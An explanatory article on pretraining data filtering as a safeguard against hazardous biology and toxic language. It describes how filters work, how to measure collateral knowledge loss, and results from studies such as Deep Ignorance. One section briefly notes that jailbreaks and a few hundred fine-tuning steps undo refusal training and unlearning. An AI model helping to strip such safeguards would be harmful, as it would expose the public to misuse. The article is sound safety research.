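# What Is Lost When Hazardous or Toxic Text Is Filtered from Language Model Pretraining Data

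## What filtering removes and what can be lost with it

Pretraining data filtering removes selected text from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers have long filtered for quality, throwing out spam, duplicates and garbled pages. Filtering for safety is meant to keep the model from learning certain things, such as how to make a virus spread more easily between mammals, or from picking up certain ways of talking, such as racial abuse. But the discarded text might also have taught the model things the developer wanted it to learn. Anyone deciding whether to filter needs to estimate that loss, and the estimate depends on how models acquire knowledge from text.

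### How a model picks up what it knows

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus and adjusts the weights, batch by batch, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. If many pages say that mitochondria supply the cell with energy, the model learns to complete such a sentence correctly and can later answer a question about it.

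In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that each time a fact appears in the training text, the model assigns it a slightly higher probability, but some of that gain fades as training moves on to other text. On this account, a model can easily lose a fact that appears in very few documents, and deleting those documents should keep the model from learning it.

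In the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), how often a fact occurred did not by itself determine when models learned or forgot it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that models don't usually learn facts in isolation. Text about one fact can give a model enough information to work out another, or at least make a good guess. A model may therefore recover part of what a filter removed, but it may also learn less about subjects the filter was supposed to leave alone.

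### Where the filter sits

Developers filter text after collecting it and before training on it. Common Crawl, the archive of scraped web pages behind many training corpora, is too large for people to read. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) put it at around 250 billion pages. To remove toxic and explicit material, developers block web addresses, match documents against word lists, or run classifiers, which are small models that score how likely a document is to be unwanted. They usually start with the steps that need the least computation, so that the more demanding ones have less to process.

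In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this sort for dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful applications. They made a word list by having a language model extract characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two listed terms and go straight into the training corpus. The rest go to a classifier trained on biology documents labelled by experts and general text labelled by a language model. The pipeline removes documents that score above a threshold, and the model trains from scratch on what is left. A stricter variant skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms.

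The filter might receive three documents: a research paper on how a strain of bird flu became transmissible through the air, the chapter on viruses from a college biology textbook, and a court's opinion in a contract dispute. The court opinion contains no listed terms and passes. The paper and the chapter both discuss pathogens and hosts, so both go to the classifier, which should discard the paper and keep the chapter. The stricter variant discards the chapter too. Even the classifier will sometimes be wrong, because the words themselves are poor evidence. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security.

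All of this is document filtering, which keeps or discards each document whole. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, either replacing them with a placeholder or leaving them visible to the model but excluding them from the training signal, and keep the rest of the document. They do this partly because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from stray phrases quoted in them. A document filter has to let such fragments through or discard a lot of harmless text to remove them.

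### Why developers filter

Most developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They do this in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and it mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge while leaving that knowledge in the weights. A cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can get around the refusal, and so can fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new text. Anyone with modest hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind in several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Fine-tuning can also rapidly reverse unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a body of knowledge, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER*.

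If a model never learned the hazardous knowledge, a jailbreak cannot extract it, and an attacker who has the weights must teach the model the subject, which takes data and computing time. For that reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open weights, and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify a release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe it as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. Filtering matters for closed models too. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of what developers do about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, lists only two interventions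 on the model itself, filtering and post-training.

### Target, adjacent and general domains

The three imaginary documents stand for three bodies of knowledge. The target domain is what the developer wants to keep out of the model, here dual-use virology. The adjacent domain is nearby benign knowledge that the developer wants to keep, here college biology. The general domain is everything far from the target, such as law. Many papers call the target the "forget" set and combine the other two into the "retain" set. This grouping is unfortunate because one would expect the damage to be in the adjacent domain.

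*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) similarly sorts biology knowledge into three colours. Green is general biology, yellow is expert-level virology and techniques such as reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence), and red is instructions for making a weapon. The strategy is to remove yellow knowledge to prevent access to red, while keeping as much green as possible. Most of the knowledge targeted for removal is therefore not weapons knowledge. Yellow includes the engineering of viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and gene therapy depends on them, so even a filter that made no mistakes would remove useful knowledge.

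### Four ways to pay

Filtering can remove adjacent knowledge in two ways. The classifier can make mistakes, such as removing a textbook chapter along with a hazardous research paper. Even a perfect classifier would remove benign knowledge contained in hazardous documents, such as the explanation of how receptors and immune cells work in a paper on airborne flu. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and benign knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A college student's question about viral replication draws on much of the same material as a question the developer wants the model to be unable to answer.

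Filtering could also reduce general capability, though less obviously. A virology paper is also an example of careful prose and statistical reasoning, and good scientific text is a small part of the web. For one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed from the last stage of pretraining with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science about the same. They also caution that removing this much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

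Filtering can also weaken the model's ability to recognise bad content and the developer's ability to steer the model away from it. A moderation tool has to recognise abuse, and a model in refusal training has to distinguish the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. Some steering methods also depend on the model having an internal representation of the undesired trait, which the developer suppresses while the model writes. Rathi and Radford raise the general worry that a model might need the undesired knowledge in order to respond to it properly. This loss is different from forgetting some biology, and a quiz on biology or law won't detect it.

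Filtering can also remove the language of particular groups of people and mentions of them in other people's writing. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. In one example, automated systems flagged a sentence praising a work's "most compelling characters", among them a drag queen, but human annotators would have kept it. A word list of sexual vocabulary flags text regardless of who wrote it or why, so it catches the writing of sex educators and queer writers along with pornography. The filtered corpus may contain much less writing by and about these people, even if a model trained on it does well on school subjects.

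### Removing a fact and removing a manner of speaking

Hazardous knowledge and toxic language are different kinds of target for a filter. Hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts, such as which mutations let a flu strain pass between ferrets. A model can hardly produce such a fact unless its training data included it or something close to it, and only a small set of documents contains it. Removing those documents removes the fact, apart from what the model can infer. Toxicity is a manner of speaking that needs no special information and turns up in forums, novels, song lyrics, court records and news reports about abuse. Because an insult consists largely of ordinary words, the filtered data still contains nearly all of them, as Rathi and Radford observe, but not in their toxic use.

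Studies disagree about how much filtering harms a model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology text and saw no damage to unrelated abilities, whereas Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in work that Albalak and colleagues review, removed toxic text and got models that were worse at detecting toxicity. To explain the disagreement, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can build a lasting safeguard against harmful knowledge. They suspect that the opposite idea, that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour in order to resist it, holds only for propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in some way.

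Distinguishing facts from manners of speaking helps a developer decide which losses to check for first, though the line isn't perfectly sharp, since helping someone plan an attack takes both facts and a willingness to help. A developer who filters out facts would first check whether neighbouring facts were lost too. If the target is a manner of speaking, the first checks would be whether it has become harder to recognize and control that speech, and how the filter affects groups whose speech resembles it on the surface.

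### The two recurring tests

The usual measure of whether filtering has reduced a model's hazardous knowledge of biology is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li and colleagues released the benchmark, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The public version that *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses has 1,273 four-choice questions, so random guessing would score about 25%. One sample question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a student of gene therapy might well need to know.

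The questions are a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, called the yellow zone. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore also report results on 868 questions that other models failed to guess from the answer options alone, and on a version in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

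The standard test of what the developer wants to keep is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The model gets a handful of worked examples at most, because the test is meant to measure what the model learned in pretraining.

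MMLU covers both the adjacent and the general domain, and researchers have to divide its subjects themselves. O'Brien and colleagues use high-school and college biology for the adjacent domain. They exclude virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the target, and count the other 53 subjects as general. Those 53 include anatomy and clinical knowledge, which other researchers would place much closer to the target.

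### Medicine as a stand-in target

Rathi and Radford, for example, filter out medicine, which is not generally considered a dangerous subject for a model to know. They did not have the resources to train models large enough to show measurable skill at anything truly dangerous, and a test can't show a filter's effect on a model that would have failed without it. Medicine is easier to study because text is plentiful and licensing exams supply ready-made questions. It is also closely related to biology, much as dual-use virology is. Glarou and Jaggi also use medical knowledge as their target.

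Where to draw the boundary of a filtered topic is still a choice. Rathi and Radford count symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology as medical, but exclude psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, and biochemistry without a medical use. Virology, the target in the running example, is therefore only a small part of their category, which includes text from news stories and advice columns as well as journals. A model probably loses more biology when all medical text is removed than it would with a narrow virology filter, though the medical experiments alone can't show how much more.

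## Designing a comparison that can detect the loss

A developer can measure the loss from filtering by training one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, then giving both the same tests. But the loss may be a few percentage points in one neighbouring subject, and many other things change test scores by that much. Before training, the developer therefore has to decide how to keep the two runs alike, what will replace the removed text, how long to train, how many times to repeat each run, which tests to use, and how large a loss would matter.

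### Matched runs

Comparing a filtered model with another developer's unfiltered model is of little use. The unfiltered baseline that O'Brien and colleagues trained gets about 53% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, gets 72%. A developer who used Llama as the baseline for a filtered model would attribute to the filter a gap that comes largely from the amount of training.

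Matched runs avoid this problem by training models alike except for whether the data was filtered. The models in the Deep Ignorance experiments had the same size and settings and trained on the same number of tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues can attribute the differences between them to filtering. Matched runs take a lot of compute, and each of these kept 128 high-end chips busy for about five days.

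### What fills the gap

Suppose a corpus holds 100 billion tokens and the filter removes 10 billion. The developer could train the filtered model on the remaining 90 billion without replacing the removed text. Both models then train on each surviving document once, so any difference on general text must come from the missing documents or the shorter training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a collection of simple stories in English and Spanish, removing the Spanish and training once on the rest. This design suits someone who wants to know what the removed text contributed. It overstates the loss for a developer with a fixed computing budget, who would use the saved computation to train on other text.

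The easiest way to make up for the removed tokens is to repeat some of the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. A model usually learns less from text the second time, but the repetition still gives it extra training on subjects the filter left alone, which can hide a loss. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, from English Wikipedia and kept the number of training steps the same. The filtered model became better than the unfiltered one at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, because more of its training had gone to them, but it was worse on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Someone who tested only culture, geography and history would conclude that filtering had improved the model.

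Fresh text drawn at random from the web avoids the repetition but also lowers the share of biology, since little of it is about biology. A lower score in college biology might then result from losing those particular virology papers, or only from training on less science. Replacing the virology papers with benign general biology papers helps to separate these explanations, because the share of biology stays about the same. Any remaining loss comes from something the replacements don't contain.

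O'Brien has since said, without giving figures, that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text offset most of the damage to benign knowledge in the Deep Ignorance project. Comparing the published models can't isolate this effect, because the model that received replacement documents in the last stage of pretraining also had a more lenient filter in that stage than the strictly filtered model did. To measure the effect, a developer needs one more training run with the same filter and different replacement text.

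Over the same number of training steps, a model learns to predict fewer tokens with token filtering than with document filtering. A hidden token still takes up space in the training batch, but the model learns nothing from predicting it, whereas a document filter replaces what it removes with other text. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering slightly lowered the loss on general text and token filtering slightly raised it, at all four model sizes. Part of that difference may come from the replacement text rather than from how well each method chooses what to remove.

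### Size, length and repeats

The result of a comparison can also depend on model size and training length. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered Common Crawl with several versions passed through ordinary quality filters. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave a lower loss throughout training. For larger models, the unfiltered text gave the lower loss if training went on long enough, and it did so sooner the larger the model. Those filters remove poor text rather than hazardous text, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason to run the comparison at two or three model sizes before applying its result to a much larger model.

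Two training runs on identical data end with slightly different scores if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random starting weights and document order. Shilov and colleagues averaged their Wikipedia results over three independent runs, which was practical because the models had only 254 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models once. They averaged task loss over four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from the last tenth of the run, comparing each with the unfiltered model at the same step. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but can't show how much the result would change with another seed.

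The scoring can vary too. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues report that their unfiltered model scores 47.1% on it in one table and 51.9% in another, and they don't explain the difference. One of their filtered models scores about 54% in both, so filtering appears to improve the score by seven points or by two, depending on the table. A gain or loss of that size on this test is therefore weak evidence that filtering had an effect.

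### Tests at graded distances

If filtering causes a loss, the loss should be largest on topics closely related to the filtered material and smaller on less related ones. A developer who filters dual-use virology might therefore test the model on WMDP-Bio, then on MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions, then on immunology, college biology, chemistry and finally law. An equal drop on all of them would point to another cause, such as a training run that went badly.

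Researchers have built such ladders from running text as well as from exam questions. Rathi and Radford, who target medicine, measure the loss on medical articles, on biology articles, and on articles from physics, mathematics and philosophy. Glarou and Jaggi divide the biology rung further by sorting bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, into eight subjects close to medicine, such as immunology and microbiology, and eighteen others.

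The test text must not itself have gone through the filter. Glarou and Jaggi's measure of general loss uses held-out web documents that survived the filter, and on these the filtered models did better than the unfiltered ones, by 0.02 to 0.03. On MMLU's biology questions the same models did worse, by 0.30 to 0.49. (Both figures are losses per token, so lower is better.)

The first result was almost inevitable. The filter removed 20% of the corpus but the number of training steps stayed the same, so the filtered model trained on about 25% more text of the kind used in the test. The test also leaves out the benign documents that the filter removed by mistake. There were many of these, since only 45% of the documents above the cut-off in a labelled sample were medical. If losing the other 55% made the model worse at predicting similar documents, this test could not show it.

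Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the test and the filter may share blind spots, and they also use outside tests. Rathi and Radford have a milder form of this problem because they cleaned their test articles with the same labelling method they used to train their filter. If that method mislabels a biology term as medical, the term disappears from both the training signal and the biology test.

A developer can avoid these problems by setting aside a random sample of the corpus before filtering and having people, or an unrelated model, label it. The benign documents that the filter would have removed are worth scoring separately, since the damage is likely to be greatest there.

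### Multiple-choice shortcuts

Most of the available exams are multiple-choice, and a model can often pick the right option without knowing the answer. For example, always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. To find the questions that can be guessed, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and each model got more than half right. One of them had a knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

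All three models picked the correct option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing at random would all be correct on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a cleaned subset. Their unfiltered model scores 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the cleaned subset.

For the version that hides the options, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length so that short answers have no advantage, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. This can't work for questions such as "which of the following", so they left out 197 and kept 1,076. The model can no longer compare the options, and scores fall steeply. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops from 72% to 46%.

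Shortcuts make a filtered model look more knowledgeable about the target than it is. On a test of benign biology, they can also hide a loss, because the filtered and unfiltered models both keep getting the guessable questions right. If a third of the questions were guessable, a nine-point loss on the others would appear as a six-point loss on the whole test.

The dropped questions still test some biology, though. One strictly filtered model scored 24 points below the unfiltered model on the dropped questions and 9 points below it on the cleaned subset. Perhaps it takes some knowledge of the field to see which option sounds right.

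A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-style documents, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training both the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the cleaned WMDP-Bio questions and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

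### Accuracy and task loss

Small models take little enough compute to train several times, but they do so badly on exams that filtering can't lower their scores much. When Rathi and Radford tried their benchmarks on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered models did too poorly to show whether filtering had any effect. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 4% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It will average 28%. If filtering destroys half of what it knows, it will average 26.5%, and noise can easily hide a difference of 1.5 points.

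Task loss is more sensitive than accuracy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, so it can differ between two models even when both answer incorrectly. For example, suppose a question asks which part of the cell supplies energy. The unfiltered model gives "mitochondria" a probability of 2%, the filtered model gives it 0.5%, and both give "nucleus" 5%. Both models are wrong, so their accuracy is the same, but task loss is 3.9 for the unfiltered model and 5.3 for the filtered one.

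Glarou and Jaggi, whose largest model has about a billion parameters, use task loss for this reason. They show the model a question without answer options and average the loss over the tokens of the correct answer. The rise in loss of 0.30 to 0.49 on MMLU biology means that the filtered models assigned a typical token of the correct answer 26% to 39% less probability than the unfiltered models did.

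A difference in loss is hard to convert into a number of correct exam answers. A model that has rarely seen a field's vocabulary may also give all of the field's terms a low probability, which raises the loss even where the model could still tell a right answer from a wrong one. To limit this effect, Shilov and colleagues train a small correction to how readily the model produces each token before they measure the loss. Accuracy is easier to interpret once the models are large enough to score well above chance, and it then makes sense to report both loss and accuracy.

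### The smallest loss a test can detect

MMLU has 454 biology questions, 310 at the high-school level and 144 at the college level. A model might do better or worse on a different sample of questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 454), or 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is √2 times as large, or 3.3 points. To be 95% confident that the models really differ, the developer needs a gap of 1.96 times that, which is about 6.5 points, or 30 questions.

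This test would miss even a true loss of 6.5 points about half the time, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance. A loss would have to be about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question, which this calculation does not do. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference in scores and can be set aside. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, or 91 of them. If filtering had done no harm, each model should be right on about half of the 91, and a split at least as uneven as 55 to 36 would occur only about 5% of the time. That split is a gap of about 4 points, so pairing the answers lowers the threshold from 6.5 points to about 4. If the models differed on only 10% of the questions, the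 threshold would be about 3 points.

Pairing does not remove the variation caused by random seeds. Suppose the biology scores of runs on identical data have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one filtered and one unfiltered run, the threshold rises from about 4 points back to 5.8. With three of each, it is 4.8. Few developers can afford six large runs, but they could repeat a small run several times to estimate the variation between seeds, then take that estimate into account when comparing a single pair of large runs.

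A loss is much easier to detect in the general domain. Glarou and Jaggi use 9,253 MMLU questions from outside science and engineering, enough for even an unpaired comparison between two models scoring near 50% to detect a gap of 1.4 points. So the usual benchmarks are most sensitive far from the filtered topic, where a narrow filter should do little damage, and much less sensitive in neighbouring subjects.

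This is why "no degradation observed" is a weaker claim than "no degradation". O'Brien and colleagues make both claims, reporting "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" in their abstract but calling the filtered models' general capabilities "unaffected" in a chart caption. Rathi and Radford write that they see "no noticeable degradation" on the subjects they wanted to keep, but they mention a slight loss in biology from token filtering in the caption of the accompanying chart. Suppose a filtered model scores one point lower on the 454 questions, where the paired threshold is about 4 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5, and a developer might care a great deal about a loss of 5.

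To support the stronger claim, the developer has to state the largest acceptable loss in advance, then show that the whole interval lies below it. The limit should depend on the model's purpose. A company building a biology tutor might accept a loss of 3 points, and one building a coding assistant might accept 10. Naming the main tests beforehand also helps, because about three of MMLU's 57 subjects would show a significant change by chance even if filtering had no effect.

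If the limit is 3 points and the models differ on 20% of the questions, 454 questions are too few to rule out a 3-point loss, even if both models get the same score. The developer would need about 850, so it would have to find or write some 400 more biology questions.

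## Measured losses in neighbouring fields

Several research groups have trained matched models with and without filtering and tested them on subjects close to the one removed. In the most sensitive of these experiments, filtering out medical text reduced performance in biology about a third as much as in medicine, and barely affected more distant subjects. Exam scores usually show a smaller loss in biology, or none distinguishable from noise. But none of the groups working with text set a maximum acceptable loss in biology and then showed that the actual loss was below it.

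### A filter for medicine

Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. For the filtered runs, they ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked until a fifth of the tokens were gone. They measured task loss on medical questions (many from entrance and licensing exams for doctors), on MMLU's biology questions, and on MMLU questions from other subjects. The table gives the rise in task loss over an unfiltered model of the same size.

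| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 |

In the largest model, the filter lowered the probability of a typical token in the correct answer by 72% in medicine, 36% in biology and 3% in the general subjects.

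The last column is a rough measure of how selective the filter is. For every unit the filter added to the loss in medicine, it added about a third of a unit in biology. A second filter that added the same 1.27 in medicine but only 0.20 in biology would have a ratio of 0.16, and a developer should prefer it. The ratio is useful for little beyond comparing filters on the same tests. It doesn't mean that the model lost a third of its biology, or even a third as much biology as medicine. Loss is a logarithm, and in terms of probability the fall in biology is half the fall in medicine. The medical and biological questions also differ in difficulty and answer length.

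Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, so some of the variation between sizes is probably noise. The results on general subjects suggest how much. At 224 million parameters, the filtered model did better on these subjects by 0.10, and there is no obvious reason why filtering should help only at that size. A rise of 0.03 is therefore indistinguishable from zero. Biology shows a rise at every size, each at least three times as large as this noise, and that consistency is better evidence than any one of the four runs could give.

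One result from the same experiments doesn't fit this ordering. For the smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi also compared the loss on running text, using articles from PubMed, an archive of medical research, and biology abstracts from bioRxiv. Depending on the training algorithm, filtering raised the loss in biology, the neighbouring field, 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as in medicine, the target.

They don't explain why. The kind of text may matter, because an abstract packs technical terms into a few sentences, while a full article has long stretches of ordinary scientific prose that a filtered model can still predict well, which lowers its average loss. The filter may also have removed a good deal of biology directly, since more than half of the documents above its cut-off were not medical. A developer who tests the target field with one kind of text and its neighbour with another can't be sure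 that a difference in loss reflects a difference in knowledge.

Rathi and Radford trained larger models on the same corpus, with nearly the same definition of medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, their models did well enough on exams for accuracy to be informative. Before testing, they trained each model on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly reading comprehension, to familiarise it with the format. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered the score on MMLU's biology questions, and filtering made no visible difference on the remaining subjects, scientific or otherwise. Rathi and Radford show these scores only in a chart, and MMLU has only a few hundred biology questions, so a real loss of three points would look much the same as no loss.

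The models also answered common medical searches posed as open questions, and their answers illustrate the near-chance exam scores. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model replied that a cold typically occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. It had evidently learned the word "cold" from weather reports. Another model, trained with the medical tokens masked, answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to botulism. Both answers are fluent, and the filtered models responded to everyday non-medical instructions nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

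These absurd answers count as a success in the experiment, because its aim was to remove medical knowledge. They would be a serious failure for a developer who wanted to filter out only dual-use virology, since questions about cold symptoms are harmless and the filter should not affect the answers.

### Filters for weapons-related knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a narrower category of text, dual-use biology, and trained a larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from mid-training, the shorter final stage that gives more weight to specialised and high-quality text.

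These shares are far larger than dual-use virology could explain. The filter's word list has 6,178 terms, and a random sample includes "bioinformatics", "in situ hybridisation" (a way of locating a gene in a tissue sample) and "taq dna polymerase", the enzyme laboratories use to copy DNA. The filter discarded any document with two terms from the list, however harmless. The weaker filter used the same word list in the main stage. In mid-training, it passed flagged documents to the classifier, removed 4.96% of the documents, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

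O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the classifier in the main stage. Their results for all the combinations are below, in per cent. PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Main stage | Mid-training | WMDP-Bio, cleaned | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
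|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list | Classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| Classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

All four filters brought the model close to the 25% chance level on WMDP-Bio with the options hidden. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag barely changed, which suggests that the model kept its general competence. They are little evidence about its knowledge of biology, because a model could do well on both without knowing anything about cells. The apparent gains on LAMBADA are unreliable because the paper reports two different scores for the unfiltered model.

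MMLU is the only test in the table that includes benign biology, but the table gives a single score for all 57 subjects. That score fell by 1.7 points when the word list was used in both stages. Chance in the selection of questions would not readily explain this drop, because with MMLU's 14,042 test questions, a gap of 1.2 points between two models is statistically significant even in an unpaired comparison.

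A fall of 1.7 points corresponds to about 240 questions. High-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics have only 720 questions between them, so they can hardly account for the whole fall. The model would have had to lose 33 points on those four subjects, which would take a score of 50% to well below chance. If the fall is real, part of it must come from other subjects. Medicine and anatomy are the obvious candidates, and O'Brien and colleagues count both as general knowledge.

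There are also reasons to doubt that the fall is real. The model with the classifier in both stages scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU than the one with the word list in the main stage, although its filter was more lenient. Differences of about a point can evidently arise between runs by chance. The scoring adds some uncertainty too. The unfiltered model gets 44.9% in one of the paper's tables and 45.7% in another, so the weaker filter appears to lower the score by 0.1 or 1.0 points, depending on the table. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by word list alone lowered the average of the four general tests, which fell by about half a point. A small loss from the stricter filter seems more likely than not, but these runs aren't enough to determine its size or how much of it was in biology.

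In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a small language model they had fine-tuned to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many documents as the unfiltered one, then trained pairs of models that they describe only as medium-sized. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

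That is a drop of 2.9 points, yet Chen and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 33%. The difference comes from the chance level. Only the part of a score above the 25% that guessing would earn reflects knowledge. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost about 33% of the above-chance score. Subtracting chance is appropriate here, but it magnifies the uncertainty. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that margin is one standard error, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model also had very little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a model that had a lot.

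By the same calculation, the stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% of the above-chance score on the cleaned WMDP-Bio questions and 9% on MMLU. Their weaker filter removed 50% and 0.5% respectively, though the MMLU loss is about 5% if calculated from the scores in the paper's other table. Even with the least favourable of these figures, the proportional loss was several times larger on WMDP-Bio, which tests the targeted knowledge, than on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge.

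Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of benign ability: MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, computer code and prose. They measured code and prose by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, and the others by accuracy. None of the five got significantly worse at the filter setting they chose. They don't give the scores for this result, so a reader can't work out how large a drop in biology would have counted as significant. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology, as one would expect if the damage spreads from the filtered topic to related ones. The mathematics results were erratic, better than the unfiltered model's at some settings and worse at others.

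Chen and colleagues' favourable result may also be partly due to selection. They compared three versions of the filter at a range of settings, then reported the best version at a setting that worked well, using the same tests to choose it and to report the result. Some of the combinations they tried will have done well by luck. One version left the model slightly better at answering the harmful questions than no filter did, although it included the classifier that had come first in a trial on artificial documents. They suggest that this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones. A fresh pair of training runs at the chosen setting would show how much of the advantage remains.

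### Virus proteins and their relatives

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in letters that the developer has hidden. They don't process text and can't answer a question about virology, so the results are not direct evidence of what a chatbot would lose in biology. But protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins without relying on a classifier to guess what a document means. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, and repeated the comparison at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

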